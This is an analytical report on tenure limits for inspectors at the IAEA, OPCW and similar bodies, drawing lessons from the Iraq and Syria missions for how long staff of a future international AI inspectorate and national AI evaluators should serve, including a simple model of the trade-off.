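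The other part became the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states adopt voluntarily. It requires them to tell the IAEA about their whole nuclear fuel cycle, including work that involves no nuclear material, and gives inspectors wider access. With the new measures, the IAEA set out to judge whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It also began to use intelligence and open sources systematically.

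The IAEA now needed staff who could work with evidence that the old system had excluded. Some had to interpret environmental samples and, later, commercial satellite images, while others had to search large collections of trade data and press reports for inconsistencies. Such evidence rarely settles a question alone. At the 1994 symposium a British official, G. Andrew, cautioned that environmental monitoring was unlikely to prove whether undeclared activities existed, though it would let the IAEA raise reasonable questions with a state, whose answers staff would then have to judge for credibility.

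The reforms therefore made both current technical knowledge and inspection experience more valuable. High-resolution commercial satellite images became available only at the end of 1999, so at first the IAEA was unlikely to find long-serving inspectors who could interpret them. But an analyst who judges whether a country's account of its nuclear history is complete benefits from having followed that country for years. The IAEA's decision to end the inspectors' exemption from the seven-year limit roughly a decade after the Additional Protocol therefore looks badly timed.

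How far the culture changed is less certain. Findlay credits the department with a more investigative approach and closer cooperation between inspectors and analysts, and at the book launch he mentioned better training and debriefing of inspectors. But in 2002 Zak urged the IAEA to abandon its "don't rock the boat" culture and to praise inspectors who reported politically embarrassing problems. Findlay writes that the underlying assumptions of today's staff are "simply unknown". He recommends a survey by outside management experts that would cover, among other things, how the rotation policy affects safeguards culture. Until someone conducts such a survey, the claims that the seven-year limit keeps the culture fresh and that it prevents a professional culture from forming are both guesses.

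### What the Iraq team remembered

The Action Team's own experience is more direct evidence of the effects of turnover. The Security Council had expected the work in Iraq to take months, and the IAEA did not plan for a long commitment. Baute reports that so many people left at the end of 1993 that only the team leader remained to provide continuity. The team went through what he calls a serious struggle, and newcomers had to rebuild its knowledge of the programme.

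The team responded by putting what it knew into structured databases and sharing it widely among colleagues, restricting it only where its sensitivity required. Baute believes this lesson, learned "the hard way" in 1994, was essential to the team's later success. Because the team recorded its knowledge as it worked, it did not depend on the usual remedy of asking each person to write a handover note in their last month.

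The return to Iraq in 2002 tested the databases. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors on 16 December 1998, according to one of its reports reproduced by the Acronym Institute, and no weapons inspections took place for almost four years. Meanwhile, governments claimed, based partly on defectors' stories and Iraqi purchases, that Iraq had revived its programme. When inspectors returned in November 2002, nearly all the senior staff who had worked in Iraq between 1994 and 1998 had left, again because of turnover. Baute, as director of what the IAEA now called the Iraq Nuclear Verification Office, was almost the only one who remained.

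His office had spent the gap preparing. It had databases of Iraqi sites, equipment and personnel, and an account of the old programme that it had checked against Iraqi documents. It also drew on the experience of former inspectors. Baute writes that within three months it was able to address most of the concerns member states had raised. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, though he wanted more time to complete the investigation. According to a *Newsweek* article reprinted with Baute's account, there had been 247 inspections at 147 sites by that date.

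The IAEA's assessment was right. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and, as Baute notes, did nothing to contradict it. Baute was describing his own office's success, but the article also cites the findings of David Kay, who had led the Survey Group, in support of the same conclusion.

Retained knowledge was only one reason for the success. Inspectors could also go where they liked, unlike their predecessors in the 1980s, and Kelley writes that by 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively in the hope of avoiding an invasion. Still, a team starting from nothing probably could not have dealt with most of the claims in three months, because inspectors had to know what had been in a workshop in 1998 to judge whether a machine there was new and suspicious.

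Both supporters and critics of the seven-year limit can cite this episode. The Iraq office had lost almost all its senior staff and still gave the Security Council a correct assessment, which suggests that good records and access to former colleagues can replace much of the expertise that departing staff take with them. However, the first wave of departures did serious harm before the team learned to limit the damage, and the team had four years without field inspections in which to prepare for the second. The office also had more than 20 professionals for a single country. Few other states get that much attention, so a departing inspector elsewhere is less likely to leave behind records of the same quality.

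The American deputies on the Iraq team changed more often than a seven-year limit would have required. Kelley names three who served in turn between 1992 and 2004, about four years each, all on loan from US national laboratories. The arrangement evidently worked for a post that depended on weapons expertise and was supported by permanent IAEA staff and a growing archive.

Some of the knowledge gained in Iraq lasted. When Libya gave up its secret programme in late 2003, the IAEA could send its own team of centrifuge experts. It had none in 1991, and Kelley attributes the change to the experience it gained in Iraq. The agency still had to borrow two weapons specialists from nuclear-armed states. In 2023, however, SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, wrote in the preface to Kelley's study that the experience of the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya had been poorly preserved and that future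 inspectors could not draw on its details. The IAEA's confidential files may hold more than Smith could know about. Kelley, who took part in the events, reconstructed much of the story nearly twenty years after the work in Libya ended, with technical review from two other former inspectors.

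## Tenure rules in other international technical bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is the closest thing to a test of how a strict limit on service affects an inspectorate. The Iraq case cannot show this, because the inspectors who missed Iraq's programme were exempt from such a limit. OPCW inspectors verify that states destroy their chemical weapons and visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. The organisation adopted a seven-year limit early on and has loosened it several times since 2013.

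Comparing the OPCW with the IAEA would prove little, because international bodies differ in size, pay, mandate and workload, and any of these could explain why one keeps its expertise better than another. A rule change within one body is stronger evidence, since much else about the body stays the same. But states tend to change such rules when something has gone wrong, so other things are often changing too.

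### The OPCW's limit before 2013

The OPCW, which describes itself as a "non-career organisation", limits total service to seven years except where its rules specify otherwise. Its member states adopted this limit in July 1999 as Staff Regulation 4.4. According to CBW Events, which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, the stated purpose was to stop the OPCW from becoming a career organisation. The IAEA's Statute has a similar aim, but the IAEA also defends its limit as a way of keeping technical knowledge current.

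In 2012 Zhang and Inomata wrote that staff subject to the limit at the OPCW, and at the commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, had to leave without exception. This was nearly true of OPCW inspectors. The regulation allowed exemptions for particular categories of staff, but the OPCW had no general power to rehire former inspectors until 2014, or to extend the service of current ones until 2023. It first departed from the rule less than a year after the JIU's review, when it suddenly needed experienced people.

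### Finding inspectors for Syria

On 27 September 2013, the OPCW's Executive Council ordered the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, and inspectors had 30 days to visit every facility that Syria had listed. The decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), allowed the Secretariat to rehire, for short periods, inspectors and other experts whose term had "recently expired". The Council added that the decision set no precedent.

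The first 19 people arrived in Syria on time. Within a year, during a civil war, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 13 production, mixing and filling facilities and the removal of Syria's declared chemical agents. An inspectorate with a strict seven-year limit can evidently do demanding work.

The OPCW's Secretariat later hired a consultant, Ralf Trapp, to review the mission. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) drew on questionnaires completed by 54 current and former staff and on interviews with 33. Trapp found that the mission had depended heavily on a fairly small number of very capable people, many of whom had left by the time he wrote. The OPCW rehired some verification specialists and took on extra inspectors to cover the routine visits that colleagues in Syria could not make. This helped, but the right person was not always available, because few people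 outside the OPCW have the relevant background.

Trapp concluded that some assumptions behind the tenure policy "were not realistic". Technically excellent new staff could still need considerable time to acquire the political, legal and arms control experience that the work requires. He warned that rotating staff too often could dilute expertise, and that rehiring or contracting out was not a reliable remedy. His explanation matches the distinction between current technical knowledge and inspection experience, though he did not estimate how long inspection experience takes to acquire.

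Many of his sources had lost or would lose their jobs under the limit, so they had an interest in the matter, and the Secretariat commented on his analysis before he completed it. He also wrote that the OPCW's rigid design and a decline in routine verification work, neither of them related to tenure, had already reduced its depth in several areas. Longer contracts could not have given inspectors practice at working in a war zone, because the OPCW had never sent anyone into one.

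Trapp wrote that sixteen years of routine verification had produced an institutional culture unsuited to anything else, and he wanted staff to take a less mechanical view of verification, one less confined to what states declare. The culture he described closely resembles the habit of mind that Findlay described at the IAEA before 1991. This is awkward for supporters of the limit, because the culture developed in a body that was supposed to replace all its inspectors every seven years. By 2013 the limit had been in the regulations long enough to replace the inspectorate twice, so the newcomers must have learned the habit from the people they replaced or from procedures that stayed in place.

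### Rehiring as a regular practice

The OPCW's member states made rehiring a general option in December 2014. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) allowed the Director-General to rehire a former inspector for up to three years, after at least one full year away, if no other qualified candidate was available. Rehired people could make up no more than 20 per cent of inspectors. The states again called the measure exceptional and said it set no precedent for most other staff.

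When the Executive Council reviewed the measure three years later, it described rehiring as "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" in the inspectorate. In OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), it recommended dropping the requirement that inspectors spend at least one year away before being rehired, so a break of any length would be enough. The states renewed the power in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024, each time after considering the Secretariat's account of how it had worked. They still describe it as exceptional and interim, although the OPCW has relied on it for more than a decade.

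In a vacancy notice for rehired inspectors, the OPCW asks for at least six years' previous service in the inspectorate. It is therefore using its rehiring power to bring back people who served all or nearly all of a full term.

Rehiring former inspectors can raise average experience only modestly. Suppose the OPCW has 100 inspectors, of whom 80 are ordinary inspectors spread evenly over seven years of service, with an average of 3.5 years. If the other 20 are rehired veterans halfway through a three-year term, they have about 8.5 years each, and the overall average rises to 4.5. To sustain this, the OPCW would have to rehire almost seven people a year, while only about eleven ordinary inspectors would reach the limit. More than half of those who left would have to come back, which helps explain Trapp's difficulty in finding the right people.

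A single experienced team leader may matter more than such averages indicate, because she trains the others. When the OPCW's member states renewed the power to rehire inspectors, they asked that those rehired mentor colleagues, join cross-training and add to the technical databases. The OPCW is in effect paying people to return and finish a handover that should have taken place before they left.

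### The departures of 2023

The clearest figures on how the limit affects skills are from 2023. In OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), the member states noted that 21 inspection team leaders would reach the end of their tenure that year and that the OPCW expected a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. The departures took place as forecast. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) reports that 35 inspectors, including the 21 team leaders, reached the limit in 2023.

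The limit was only one cause of the shortage. The OPCW carried out few inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 to 2022, so newer inspectors could not gain the experience they needed for promotion. A career inspectorate would have lost the same practice, but it could have kept its team leaders until newer inspectors caught up. The limit also made the lost experience harder to make up, because an inspector who joined in January 2020 spent three of her expected seven years with few chances to inspect anything.

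The departures were probably concentrated in one year because the OPCW had recruited many people about seven years earlier. If it replaced those 35 people all at once, many of their successors will reach the limit together around 2030. The IAEA is less prone to this because its long-term appointments spread departures over a longer period.

The OPCW knew years in advance when staff would have to leave and still expected a shortage. A fixed end date does make recruitment easier to plan, as defenders of limits say, but a team leader with five years' experience of an inspectorate's own procedures has to be someone it has already recruited and trained. Neither of the two decisions mentions an inspection that the OPCW cancelled or did badly for lack of a leader, so it is unclear how much the departures harmed its inspections.

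The 2024 renewal also changed the ceiling slightly, from 20 per cent of the inspectors in service to 20 per cent of authorised inspector posts. This lets the OPCW have more rehired inspectors when posts are vacant. With 100 posts and 20 of them vacant, for example, the limit would be 20 rehired inspectors instead of 16.

### Extensions and second terms

Until 2023 the OPCW could rehire former inspectors but could not extend inspectors' service beyond seven years. At the Chemical Weapons Convention review conference that May, states disagreed about several verification issues, but SIPRI records that they reached or nearly reached consensus on tenure. In November they allowed such extensions. OPCW (2023) gives as one reason that the limit might hinder the Secretariat in carrying out its mandate, and notes that comparable non-career bodies applied their limits more flexibly.

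In March 2025 the Executive Council went further, after a proposal by New Zealand and Mexico. Under OPCW (2025), former staff can compete for posts that the Director-General opens to them and, if selected, serve a full second term. The table lists the four exceptions in the order states created them.

| Adopted | Who may serve | For how long | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Recently departed staff needed for Syria | Short periods | None stated |
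| December 2014 | Former inspectors | Up to three years, after a break | 20% of inspectors |
| November 2023 | Serving staff | One year at a time, up to three years | 10 posts |
| March 2025 | Former staff | Seven years, normally after three years away | 20 posts |

The tests for an extension resemble the IAEA's tests for a long-term appointment. The OPCW must need continuity in a specific function or project, and the employee must show "the highest degree of excellence". But the OPCW assesses how well the employee has managed knowledge instead of whether their technical expertise will remain useful, perhaps because three years is too short for that expertise to become very outdated. The knowledge-management test gives anyone hoping to stay a reason to record what they know.

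Under the 2025 rule a person can serve 14 years with a gap in the middle. If she works in a chemical plant or a national laboratory during the gap, she returns with inspection experience and more current technical knowledge, much as an IAEA inspector would after the sabbatical that Rockwood and colleagues proposed. The OPCW doesn't pay her while she is away, but it has no assurance that she will come back.

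The states that granted these exceptions gave up some vacancies their own nationals might have filled. Their decisions are therefore better evidence that a strict limit was causing problems than a staff survey would be. However, the states kept the limit, and their decisions of 2014, 2023 and 2025 all restate the non-career principle and set low ceilings. The decisions also relied on assessments from the Secretariat, which gains freedom with every exception.

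States have asked for annual reports on how the changes affect the Secretariat's performance, but those reports will be hard to interpret. The extensions came into force just as inspections were returning to normal after the pandemic, so junior inspectors would have gained experience anyway. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December because states had not paid about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026). A fall in inspections that winter would therefore not be evidence about the effect of the tenure changes. The power to rehire inspectors was due for another review at that month's session of the member states, which ran until 27 November (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, 2026). The Executive Council is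 to evaluate the rule on second terms in 2027.

### The test-ban commission and an older IAEA rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force. Its preparatory commission in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests. The commission's tenure rules appear in an annex to *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), in which the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) surveyed other organisations' limits before proposing to change its own.

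CTBTO professionals receive fixed-term appointments of up to three years at a time and may serve seven years in all. The stated reasons are the commission's non-career nature and the need for rotation. The limit has an exception for people whom the Secretariat needs in order to retain "essential expertise or memory", and former staff can return after a break of more than a year. The JIU's description of the CTBTO was therefore wrong on paper, unless the exception was added after 2012; IRENA gives no date for the directive that contains it. Zhang and Inomata had met the commission's personnel officials, who may have told them that in practice everyone left.

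When the CTBTO considers an exception, a special panel assesses the incumbent alongside other candidates and makes a recommendation to the Executive Secretary, who heads the commission, whereas the IAEA's formal tests concern only the employee and her post. The CTBTO's method addresses the dispute over tenure more directly, because the panel must compare a particular veteran with a particular newcomer. However, strong outsiders may not apply for a job whose holder hopes to keep it. The annex contains no figures on vacancies or on how often the commission grants exceptions. The comparison with inspectors is also loose, since the commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

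The same annex quotes an IAEA notice to staff of 25 May 1993 that already made seven years the maximum for regular professionals without a long-term contract. ElBaradei became Director General only in 1997, so Findlay must be wrong that he introduced the limit. ElBaradei may have formalised it or begun to enforce it more strictly.

Under the 1993 notice, an employee who won an unrelated post in another division began a new term of service with a new three-year contract. The later Staff Rule removed this exception by counting all continuous employment towards the seven years, whatever the post. The IAEA could therefore no longer use this exception to keep experienced staff by moving them to new work, an approach close to what Rockwood and colleagues recommended in 2019. A break of more than one year still resets the count, so former IAEA staff can return.

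### IRENA's case for longer service

IRENA advises governments on renewable energy and does not carry out inspections. In 2021 its rules normally limited professional staff to seven years, with one possible extension of up to two years for documented performance and a need for continuity. A temporary measure in 2017 had allowed everyone then in service up to four more years, so some people could stay for 13. Unlike the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, IRENA also applied a limit to its General Service staff, who do clerical and support work.

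IRENA's Director-General warned that all 151 staff would have to leave within ten years, taking the institutional memory with them. This was a projection from the rules, as IRENA was only a decade old and expected departures to begin in 2024. It expected departures of professionals to peak between 2026 and 2030. An average of 15 departures a year is about 10 per cent of the staff, close to the rate at which professionals left the IAEA in 2011. IRENA's difficulty would have been that no long-serving group remained to teach the rest, because nobody was exempt.

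He proposed removing the limit for General Service staff and letting professionals move to open-ended contracts after five years of satisfactory work, if this served the agency's long-term interests. The proposed terms for professionals closely follow those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which limits most fixed-term service to five years, in effect a long probation, and can then offer a permanent post.

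IRENA calculated that over ten years its proposal would save $4.2 million on professionals and add $2.3 million in General Service staff costs. The net saving of $1.9 million was less than 1 per cent of total staff costs. The result for professionals is the opposite of the IAEA Secretariat's 2012 estimate, in which rotation saved money.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Replacing someone costs money immediately, while the savings from the newcomer's lower salary build up each year. By the IAEA's figures, a replacement costs 74,000 euros and saves about 21,000 a year, so the IAEA recovers its money after roughly three and a half years. IRENA's calculation ended around 2030, when a typical replacement recruited in 2028 would have served only two or three years. Calculating over a longer period might have reversed the result.

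IRENA was more candid in listing the arguments for and against the change than in forecasting the loss of knowledge. The drawbacks it listed for General Service staff included fewer new ideas, fewer openings for women and for people from under-represented countries, resistance to change, and a sense of entitlement among long-serving staff. In favour of the change, it claimed that replacing an employee can cost 150 per cent of a year's salary, citing a consulting firm's article.

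IRENA's Director-General wanted staff to be able to serve longer, even though renewable energy technology changes quickly and the argument for fresh knowledge should be especially strong there. His case rested partly on IRENA's staffing structure, which he said already brought in new people regularly. Sixty of the 151 positions were outside the core budget, and many of those were tied to temporary project money. An organisation can combine a stable core with a changing group of specialists in this way, although the specialists then bear most of the insecurity.

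The paper went to IRENA's Council for its meeting of 25 and 26 May 2021. The Council was to give guidance on a recommendation, but the decision belonged to the Assembly, where all members sit. The paper is therefore evidence of what the management wanted and feared, not of how longer service worked out.

### Euratom's career inspectors

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material in the European Union from its declared use. They work for the European Commission under the general rules for EU civil servants. The Commission also employs people on temporary contracts, but its standard appointment is permanent and can last until retirement, whereas the IAEA normally limits staff to seven years.

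A permanent appointment does not keep someone in the same job. A Commission official can inspect fuel plants for five years and then transfer to energy policy. She would count as long-serving, but the inspectorate would have lost her almost as completely as if her contract had expired, although her former colleagues could still call her. Job security alone therefore does not show whether the inspectorate has kept its expertise or become set in its ways. Judging whether Euratom retains knowledge better than the IAEA would require figures for years served as an inspector.

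Euratom's inspectors also work in easier conditions. They deal with a limited group of states under a common body of law, and the Commission can penalise an operator that breaks the rules. They rarely have to ask whether a hostile government is hiding a weapons programme. A good record in those conditions would not prove that career inspectors would have done better in Iraq.

A fairer comparison is possible because IAEA and Euratom inspectors visit many of the same plants in the EU. Reviewers could take discrepancies that both inspectorates examined and check whether longer-serving inspectors noticed them sooner and explained them better. The plant, operator and state would be the same for both inspectorates, though their training and access to records would still differ. Both bodies would have to open confidential files to the same reviewers.

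## What the IAEA's experience implies for inspecting AI

No international body inspects AI yet, so the experience of the IAEA and the OPCW can only suggest by analogy how long AI inspectors should serve. An AI inspectorate would probably share some of their circumstances, such as a small multinational staff, governments that want posts for their nationals, and cases that continue after the staff working on them leave. The analogy is weakest on technology, because a power reactor runs for decades, while AI developers replace their best models several times a year.

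Some more direct evidence comes from public bodies that already test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, often before release, but has no regulatory powers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. None of the three has to satisfy governments around the world, but they compete for the same specialists an international inspectorate would need.

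### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Academics, companies and political leaders began calling for an IAEA for AI in mid-2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper lists three main criticisms of the idea: states disagree about the risks, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed. None of them concerns how long inspectors would serve. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, also records the objection that AI develops faster than institutions respond. This objection is more relevant to the dispute over tenure, because an inspectorate can't respond to a change until its staff understand it.

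Robinson (2025) proposes an agency convened by the United Nations. According to the summary in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United States and China would start negotiating immediately so that an initial agency could exist by 2028. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty with a Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese intelligence would supplement the body's work, and the treaty's challenge inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

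Staff tenure has received little visible attention in the wider debate about inspecting AI. The IAEA's founders put a phrase in the Statute about keeping permanent staff to a minimum, and it still shapes the agency's contracts. Treaty drafters may reasonably leave personnel rules until later, but a treaty that copied this phrase would commit an AI inspectorate to short service before anyone had worked out what its inspectors needed to know.

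The knowledge AI inspectors need depends on what they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's strength rests on physical verification, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes, and that there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. An inspector finds out what a model can do by setting it tasks. If the model fails, it may be incapable, or the inspector may have set the task badly, and she needs current technical knowledge to tell the difference. But if a treaty limited computing hardware, some inspectors would count chips in data centres, which is much closer to what the IAEA does.

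### How quickly an evaluator's knowledge dates

AISI's own forecasts show how hard it is to keep up with AI progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. It rates each task by how long a human expert would take, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8-fold a year to about 5.9-fold.

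Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. AISI is now developing harder tests. Even a new version of the same model can make an evaluator's findings out of date. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

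These estimates are uncertain because they cover a narrow set of cyber tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed few people on those six. However, AISI found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months in results for software tasks from METR, a non-profit research organisation.

A doubling time for models does not measure how quickly evaluators' knowledge becomes useless. Someone who learned in 2024 how to time human experts, design a fair comparison and estimate its uncertainty can still use those skills. AISI kept the same limit on text for every model so that it could compare results over time, and this method remained useful after individual tasks became too easy.

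Knowledge of what to test, and how to get a model to do its best, goes out of date much faster. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluation, gave an example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Evaluators used to check only the final result of a task, such as whether a model had booked the right flight. An AI agent, which carries out many steps on its own, may book the flight correctly and still make a serious mistake on the way, so evaluators now have to examine every step.

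Recruitment delays also do more harm when the technology moves this fast. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko said that 12 months amounted to "three generations of frontier AI models", as Computer Weekly reported. If an AI inspectorate took nine months to fill a post, as the IAEA did in 2011, then at AISI's February rate the length of task that models could complete would grow almost fourfold during the search. The new inspector would have to work on models that her predecessor had never tested.

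### How long existing evaluators keep their staff

The AI Office has a limit close to the IAEA's. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, subject to the budget. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. Transferring to another department would not usually let staff stay longer, because the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) gives six years as the general maximum for fixed-term contracts in any EU institution, though some offices, agencies and delegations can offer indefinite contracts. The AI Office opened in 2024, so few of its contract staff can reach the limit before 2030.

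The EU AI Office's difficulties so far have been with recruitment. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. Some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for a decision. The Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. An international inspectorate would also have to balance nationalities, on a larger scale. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Office had about 140 staff by mid-2026, 40 of them working on AI safety. If the two counts are comparable, the net increase was less than half of what it had planned. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the shortage of expertise as particularly acute for AI agents, where testing methods have had to change.

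CAISI's advertised terms are shorter. Its vacancy notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, allows the centre to extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. The centre may also require a one-year trial period, after which the employee must leave unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her serves the public interest. The notice cites a "severe shortage of candidates". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". He seems to regard short service as the realistic option, because such people can easily earn more in private companies.

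Politics has ended some appointments at CAISI long before a term limit would have. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head. The Associated Press also mentions other departures but gives no number. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

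AISI has gone furthest in adapting its pay. *Misuse Red Team*, its advertisement for researchers who attack AI safeguards to find weaknesses, lists most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, almost half of the total is a technical allowance added to the basic salary. The advertisement gives no contract length. It offers five days off a year for learning, with a stipend, and early access to several unreleased models. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, up from about 90 in August 2025, so it is hiring people faster than it is losing them.

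Growth can hide high turnover, however, and none of the three bodies appears to publish a turnover rate. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way. Several AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which relays a report by the *Financial Times*. The reported causes included the intense schedule for testing unreleased models, and longer contracts would not relieve that pressure.

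### A model of the trade-off

A simple model shows how the best limit on service depends on how quickly technical knowledge dates. Suppose a recruit arrives with fully current technical knowledge and no inspection experience. After t years her usefulness is

e^(−dt) × (1 − e^(−t/2))

Here e^(−dt) is the share of her technical knowledge that is still current, and d is the rate at which it dates. Her inspection experience, 1 − e^(−t/2), reaches 39 per cent of its maximum after one year, 63 per cent after two and 97 per cent after seven. Averaged over a service limit of T years, her usefulness is

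(1/T) × [(1 − e^(−dT))/d − (1 − e^(−(d + 0.5)T))/(d + 0.5)]

| Technical knowledge lost each year | 3-year limit | 7-year limit | 10-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (d = 0.05) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 18% (d = 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 39% (d = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

When knowledge goes out of date slowly, as it might for a nuclear inspector, an inspector's usefulness peaks after almost five years and then declines gently, so it hardly matters whether the limit is seven or ten years. At the faster rate of d = 0.5, usefulness peaks after 17 months, and the best limit is about two and a half years.

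Keeping staff current produces a larger gain. If training and technical work reduced d from 0.5 to 0.05, average usefulness under a seven-year limit would rise from 0.13 to 0.59. Staff could spend almost two-thirds of their time on training and technical work and still be more useful on average than under a three-year limit without it. A reduction that large may be unrealistic, but reducing d to 0.25 would still raise the seven-year figure to 0.28.

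All of these parameters are assumed. Nobody has measured d for AI evaluators, and the time they need to learn inspection is just as uncertain. At d = 0.5, three years still beats seven whether they learn twice as fast as the model assumes (0.30 to 0.18) or half as fast (0.12 to 0.09). Keeping staff current is still valuable in both cases. The slight advantage of ten years over seven at d = 0.05 disappears if people learn twice as fast.

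Vacancies favour longer service. If each departure leaves a post empty for nine months, the figures at d = 0.5 fall to 0.16 for three years of service and 0.12 for seven. With the same vacancies at d = 0.2, the figure is higher for seven years (0.30) than for three (0.27).

The case for short service depends most on the assumption that an inspector's usefulness is the product of the two kinds of knowledge, so that an inspector with no current technical knowledge is useless, however experienced she is. If usefulness were the average of the two instead, every limit would score 0.5 at d = 0.5, because each year's gain in experience would equal the loss in technical knowledge. The product suits someone who works alone and needs both kinds of knowledge, while the average is closer to a team whose members can make up for each other's gaps.

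### Different limits and an experienced core

An AI inspectorate should not apply one limit to all its staff, because some kinds of knowledge date faster than others. Specialists who try to break AI safeguards or test the newest models could have three-year contracts, renewable if they have kept up with the field. Data centre inspectors could reasonably stay for seven or ten years. Investigators who follow one developer for years would need longer still, because their value lies in remembering what the developer said before.

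The AI Office recruits technology specialists to design model evaluations and operations specialists to track each developer's dealings with the Office and flag inconsistencies, much as an experienced IAEA analyst does with a state's declarations. Both roles have the same six-year limit. That is probably too short for operations specialists, who have to notice when a company's account has changed, though it may be too long for a technology specialist who does not keep up with the field.

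Role-based limits would create disputes about which post belongs in which group. A model tester nearing her third year would have an incentive to argue that her work counted as investigation. The inspectorate could reduce these disputes by reviewing the groups every few years and letting specialists compete for long-term posts.

A protected core of experienced inspectors could support the short-term specialists. In the model, at d = 0.5, specialists who serve three years are on average 51.8 per cent current, and core inspectors who serve 14 years have on average 85.7 per cent of full inspection experience. If a specialist supplies the current knowledge on a case and a core inspector supplies the experience, together they reach 0.518 × 0.857, or 0.44. If one core inspector could support three specialists at once, the average would be 0.33 per person, compared with 0.20 if all four worked alone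 under a three-year limit. If she could support only one, the average would be 0.22, which is hardly enough of a gain to justify having a core.

The calculation assumes that the core inspectors' knowledge is correct. At the IAEA before 1991, experienced staff passed on the belief that safeguards concerned only declared material. Experienced staff in an AI inspectorate might similarly come to see their job as testing the models developers submitted, and stop asking whether a company was running a more capable one internally. Specialists who recently worked for developers are the most likely to know about such a model, so the inspectorate should let them open lines of inquiry without a core inspector's approval.

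Core inspectors would also need protection from governments. Burns lost his post at CAISI after four days, and an international agency's host country or largest funder might try to remove an inspector after an unwelcome finding. Core inspectors should have contracts that the agency can end early only on listed grounds, with a right of appeal. They should still face regular performance reviews.

### Technical work elsewhere

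Former IAEA staff have proposed that inspectors take sabbaticals in nuclear facilities, and the case for sabbaticals is stronger in AI. Suppose an evaluator's technical knowledge goes out of date at a rate of d = 0.5, and she spends six months on paid technical work elsewhere after every two and a half years of inspection. If each placement makes her fully current again, her average usefulness over seven years is 0.34, even counting the two placements, a year in total, as no use to the inspectorate. This is higher than the 0.13 for seven years without placements and the 0.20 for a three-year limit.

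The result is optimistic, because six months may not be enough to catch up completely. The evaluator might also not return, especially if the placement were with a company that could pay her several times as much. The inspectorate could require her to repay part of her salary if she stayed away, but a developer could offer her enough to cover the repayment.

Placing an inspector at a university or a national evaluator would keep her off a developer's payroll. AISI would suit well because its staff work with unreleased models. As with the nuclear sabbaticals, she should stay out of cases involving the host country's companies for a time after she returns.

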